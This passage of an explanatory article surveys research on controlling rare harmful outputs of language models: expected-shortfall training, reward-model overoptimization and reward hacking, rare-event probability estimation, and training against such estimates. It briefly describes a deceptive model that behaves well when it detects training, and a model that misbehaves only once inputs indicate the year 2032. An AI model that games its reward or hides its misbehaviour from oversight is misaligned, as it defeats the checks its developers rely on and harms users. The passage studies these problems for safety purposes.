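| Trained only for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
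| Trained only for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained separately for the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the separately trained ones. But the model trained for the worst 10% did almost as well at both levels, so turning the caution down would make users very little safer. Any benefit would have to come from more helpful answers, which this score does not measure.

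These scores came from the cost model used in training. As a cross-check, Liu and colleagues had a different model, Gemma 4, rate the answers for safety. On the harm task, the original model never beat the adjustable one, while the separately trained models won 52% to 56% of their comparisons with it. So the large gain over the original model does not depend only on the cost model's scores. However, the adjustable and separately trained models all learned from the same cost model, so comparing them could miss an error they share. Liu and colleagues left checks by human judges to future work.

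### Harm that the cost model misses

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers. Twenty contain insults, each with a true harm of 10, and the cost model scores them correctly. Five recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, with a true harm of 100, but the cost model gives them 0 because its training data contained no such answers. The other answers are harmless. The developer trains against ES over the worst 2%, or 20 answers:

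| | Before training | After training | After training, if wrong doses also earn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong doses | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Measured ES | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| True ES | 32.5 | 25 | 100 |

The wrong doses never enter the measured tail, so training on ES does nothing to remove them. A narrower tail would not help, because they would still score 0. In the last column, the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers with exact doses, and training produces more of them because they carry no penalty. UBS's hedged tranches grew in much the same way while they counted as riskless.

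An average-cost limit would also miss the wrong doses. ES prevents rare high scores from being diluted as they are in an average, but it can't fix errors in the scores.

Training can also miss a harm because the language model seldom produces it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that ordinary RLHF may rarely sample low-reward answers, and that methods that train directly on comparisons may not learn to avoid harms missing from the data. It proposes sampling low-reward answers more often during training. This helps with insults that occur once in a million answers, but not with answers that give a wrong dose and still score well.

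A learned model can also err by giving harmless answers very low scores, and training then suppresses those answers. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) addresses noisy rewards with a critic that compresses the low end of its predictions. The method reached 86.8% accuracy on dialogue tasks, compared with 85.2% for a standard method. Those tasks did not measure harm, however, and compressing the worst predictions could hide a dangerous answer.

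### How optimization finds scoring errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a limit on drift may not protect a developer if reward errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless answer with a score of 1,000 once in a million times, and another with a score of 1,000,000 once in a trillion times. A new model could raise its average score by about 10 in either of two ways:

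| Answer it uses | How often | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 1,000 | 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| Score of 1,000,000 | 0.001% of the time | 0.00015 |

Larger errors take less drift to exploit. In the limit, the average score can rise without bound while the drift approaches zero and the answers do not improve.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, optimization can keep improving the answers. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for nonsense text with very high scores, but a model that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have drifted far from the original model for almost no extra reward.

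Training only on the worst rewards blocks this exploit, because a score of 1,000,000 has almost no effect on the average of the lowest 10%. But the model can still replace an answer that scores badly with a harmful one that scores normally. Chittepu and colleagues apply the tail objective only to cost and still maximize average reward, so their method remains vulnerable to both errors.

### The 2026 measurements

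Leo Gao and co-authors showed in 2023 that as optimizing for a learned reward moves a model away from its starting point, its true reward first rises and then levels off or falls. This is called reward-model overoptimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that the pattern holds across training methods and model sizes.

A simple way to test a reward model is best-of-*N* selection, in which a language model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. All six involved the same programming task. When the reward model Starling-7B picked from 32 programs, its choice was correct 16.5 percentage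 points less often than a random pick.

Overoptimization was therefore uncommon in this test, but a small test can miss it. If the scores are wrong only for the top 0.1% of answers, picking the best of 10 lands in that range about 1% of the time, and picking the best of 1,000 does so 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues also showed that light tails are not always enough to prevent overoptimization. If scores are noisiest for bad answers, the highest scores come mostly from bad answers, and picking the highest-scoring answer can be worse than picking one at random. This could easily happen with scores for harm, since people have usually labelled few examples of the worst kinds.

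Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the best achievable result depends on the amount of human feedback. A 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people. It labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, from which much smaller reward models learned. The researchers then used those reward models to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. In their theory, the true gain is at most about

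$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where *σ* is the spread of true rewards, *K* is the drift, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The best gain in the experiments followed the square root of the logarithm of *M* closely, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%.

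These measurements were made by selecting or reweighting answers, not by repeated training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows with a small worked example that the same scoring error can favour different behaviour under each kind of optimization, so the numbers may not carry over to repeated training.

They also concern average reward, not ES. The main results of the three fine-tuning papers don't show how true harm in the tail changes as training against a learned tail continues. A developer could test this by treating a large model's scores as true harm, training a small cost model on its labels, and comparing the ES under each as the language model drifts during training. Without such a test, it is hard to say whether ES makes overoptimization start sooner or later.

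### Pessimistic scores

Developers can combine several reward models in much the same way as several critics, lowering the score when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that several such rules are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose three models give an answer scores of 8, 8 and 2. The formula gives their average, 6, when *β* is very large, about 4 when *β* is 2, and the lowest score, 2, when *β* is close to 0. When the models estimate harm instead, the pessimistic choice is the highest cost. If only one of three cost models detects a wrong dose, the answer can still enter the measured tail. As with critics, pessimism does not help if all three miss the error.

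According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier studies found that ensembles and pessimistic scores can reduce overoptimization. Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors say in the title of one of these studies, from 2023, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a pessimistic rule can beat ordinary best-of-*N*, though in a model too simple to represent real language models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a related penalty to answers whose internal features differ greatly from those of the starting model's answers.

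*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model close to its starting point as a precaution while it learns from fixed data can worsen reward hacking when it later learns from new answers.

### Limits on drift and fresh labels

Limiting optimization helps if the developer knows where to stop. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to decide how many answers each reward model should choose from, then tested that limit on the other half. Compared with choosing the best of 32 answers, the limit raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points for the six bad combinations, but by only 0.85 points across all 65. Finding the limit required knowing which answers were correct, and it is easier to check whether a program is correct than whether an answer is harmful.

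Aouad and colleagues suggest letting drift grow with the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons would allow about 0.69 more drift. That rule may allow too much drift for a tail objective. If only one comparison in 100 concerns serious harm, the effective number of comparisons is 100 times smaller, and the rule would allow 4.6 less drift.

Extra labels help slowly when the pairs are chosen without regard to their quality. Labels on the new model's own answers could help much more, because they cover whatever training has just made common. If wrong doses make up 0.5% of answers, people who check 200 at random have a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and that chance rises to 98% if training has raised the share to 2%. Some of the people checking may need medical training to recognize a wrong dose.

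Random checks become impractical for the rarest harms. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 answers, people would have to read about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it, so a developer would need another way to estimate its probability.

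## Estimating rare harmful outputs and training against the estimate

If a language model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, a developer who samples a million answers will see one on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none. A test of 100,000 answers would find no harmful answers 90% of the time, and would still find none 37% of the time if the true rate were ten times higher. Bank backtests struggled even to tell a 1% exception rate from 2%, so an ordinary backtest cannot check an estimate of a one-in-a-million rate before release.

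After release, the harm is no longer rare in absolute terms. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and at that volume a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. Switching to expected shortfall does not help, because for a harm this rare it is a multiple of the average harm, which depends on the same unknown probability.

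Models that look safe in short tests can still produce rare harmful outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

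### Two ways to estimate a tiny probability

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared estimation methods on models small enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs each, which gave them the true probabilities. Each model read a random string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output the next token it scored highest. The rare event was the model outputting a particular token chosen in advance, and they kept only target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

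Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, *q*, in which the event is common, and then corrects for having done so. If *p* is the original distribution and **1**(*x*) is 1 when input *x* causes the event and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{event}) = E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}(x)\right]$$

Suppose the event happens only when the input contains a word that normally appears once in a million inputs. If the new distribution includes it in one input in ten, 1,000 samples should produce about 100 hits. Each hit counts for 0.00001, because the word is 100,000 times as common as it normally is. The estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

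A good *q* is hard to find. One of Wu and Hilton's versions treats each position in the input separately. It rates each token by how much it raises the target's score and makes the helpful tokens more common. The other changes an input one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The first version did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

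Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values, called activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event, without searching for harmful inputs. The better version runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the last layer of activations. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part and counts the share of pairs in which the target token would score highest. 65,000 records give more than 4 billion pairs, and sorting makes the count fast.

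Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. A simpler version of activation extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the target's shortfall, was barely better than guessing the same number every time. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explained that a bell curve fitted to the bulk of the model's scores had not captured their tails, which was also the problem with the banks' normal formula.

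Wu and Hilton still want better versions of activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if the search finds no harmful input. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns each input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

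### Scoring an estimate of zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark in July 2026 and found a problem with how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. With *p* for the true probability and *q* now for the estimate, the score was

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, where lower is better. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which turned the zeros into small positive numbers. A developer with a real model could not fit this formula without already knowing the probabilities they were trying to estimate.

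Parulekar and Liu's replacement score stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Their new estimator breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, have a combined probability of one in a billion. The estimator starts with a population of simulated activations, keeps those in which the target output comes closest to being the model's top choice, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process until the target is the top choice.

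When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new estimator did best on two of the three models and tied with the pairing method on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method did better than the new estimator because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but that tendency is no more dependable as a safety margin than the banks' high VaR estimates were before 2007.

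The probabilities that the benchmark treats as true are uncertain too. For a one-in-a-billion event, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, so the standard error is nearly half the probability.

### Whole answers and missed routes

Harm usually comes from a whole answer, not a single token. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations towards those associated with harmful answers. They sampled from that version and reweighted the results to estimate the original model's risk. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated one-in-8-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings.

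Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, fine-tuned a copy of the model to make the rare event more common. They tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a text. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion texts to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 texts from the fine-tuned copy usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

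Yang and colleagues warn that such an estimate can be badly wrong even when every diagnostic looks good. Suppose a model reaches a harmful answer by one route once in 10 million times and by another route nine times in 10 million. The fine-tuned copy takes the first route half the time and almost never takes the second. A sample of 1,000 answers from the copy then contains about 500 harmful ones with equal weights, which looks ideal, but the estimated rate is one in 10 million when the true rate is one in a million.

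Liu and colleagues measured a similar problem by widening the definition of harm after the sampling was over. Their own method samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through each batch of answers, continues the promising ones several times and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to match. For one story prompt, the estimated numbers of toxic stories per 100,000 were:

| Method | Original definition | Widest definition |
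|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, about a million stories | 4.4 | 28.9 |
| Twisted SMC (an earlier method) | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, four versions | 3.8 to 4.4 | 28.5 to 33.0 |

The two earlier methods concentrated on stories that met the original definition, so they missed more than half of those that met only the wider one. The new method's advantage matters because developers often discover kinds of harm they had not thought to define.

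All these methods are new and mostly tested on small models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a general framework for the field and describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer also needs to know the risk from prompts that nobody has written yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability *p* of a harmful output for each prompt in a small test and extrapolated from the ten highest. Like the extreme-value method for hedging agents, theirs extends a fitted curve past the data. It assumes that −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it halves each time, for example:

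| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the worst prompt | Chance that it produces harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A developer who tried 1,000 such prompts once each would probably see no harmful outputs. The developer could still forecast that the 100,000 prompts the model receives after release would include one that produces a harmful output about one in every seven times it is run.

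Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. In most of these tests, they predicted the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which is easier to measure than the probability of any harmful answer.

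The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source, whereas real users may change their prompts once they learn what works. Angell and colleagues later predicted the worst-case risk on unseen prompts accurately, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used 30% to predict the other 70%, so the unseen set was only about twice as large and probably contained many of the same requests in other words.

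### Training a model to lower the estimate

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe and training the model to lower that estimate. The usual approach is adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developer trains the model on them. However, users may later find inputs that the search missed, and a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects signs that it is being trained.

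Wu and Hilton argue that training against an estimate of the probability of harmful outputs generalizes adversarial training. An importance-sampling estimate is a weighted count of the harmful inputs the search found, so training can lower it only by making the model behave better on inputs like those, which is adversarial training. Activation extrapolation gives an estimate that training can lower even if nobody has found a harmful input.

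Hilton describes a model that behaves well until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write fake news from 2032 that is convincing enough to trigger the bad behaviour. But suppose that three neurons each respond to a different sign of the date, and the model misbehaves only if all three fire. If each fires on one input in 1,000, an estimator that treats them as independent puts the risk at one in a billion. Training can then reduce the risk by weakening the connection between those neurons and the bad behaviour.

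### Where the harm could move

Training could also lower the estimate while making the model more dangerous. Suppose each of the three neurons comes to fire on only one input in 2,000, but all three always fire together. The estimate falls to one in 8 billion, while the true risk rises to one in 2,000. Because the estimator assumes independence, the objective does not penalize the neurons for firing together. Training would be unlikely to link them perfectly by chance, but a much weaker link would still raise the risk. If the other two both fired in just 1% of the cases in which the first did, the true risk would be one in 200,000, or 5,000 times what it was before training. The rating agencies made a similar mistake when they treated mortgage defaults as nearly independent.

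With importance sampling, the harm could survive on inputs the search does not reach. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. Running a new search after each round of training would help, but only with harms the search can find.

Both approaches also need a program that recognizes harm, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it does not know how to build a good enough one. It argues that the detector need not be perfect, because if it would catch a certain kind of tampering even once in a trillion attempts, the estimate is above zero and training can reduce it. That is a fair point about measurement, but training could also reduce the estimate by making the tampering harder to detect.

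No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model against such an estimate and then checks the true probability. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) comes closest. It derives a training objective from importance sampling and finds that the objective is a scaled version of ordinary adversarial training. This supports Wu and Hilton's argument but does not test the objection. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has the related goal of training models to behave well with high probability instead of in every possible case.

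Wu and Hilton's small models would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could train one of them to lower the activation-based estimate for a chosen token, then run it on another 4.3 billion inputs to see whether the true probability had fallen as much as the estimate. A token with a starting probability near one in 100,000 would work best, because even after a hundredfold drop, about 430 of the inputs would still produce it.

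Developers could use the estimates more cautiously, to choose between finished models, as Hilton also suggests. This still favors models whose risk is underestimated, though less strongly than training does. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten and a developer picks the model with the lowest estimate from ten equally risky ones, that estimate will typically be about 30 times too low. A second estimator that played no part in the choice could reveal the error if it does not miss the same harms.
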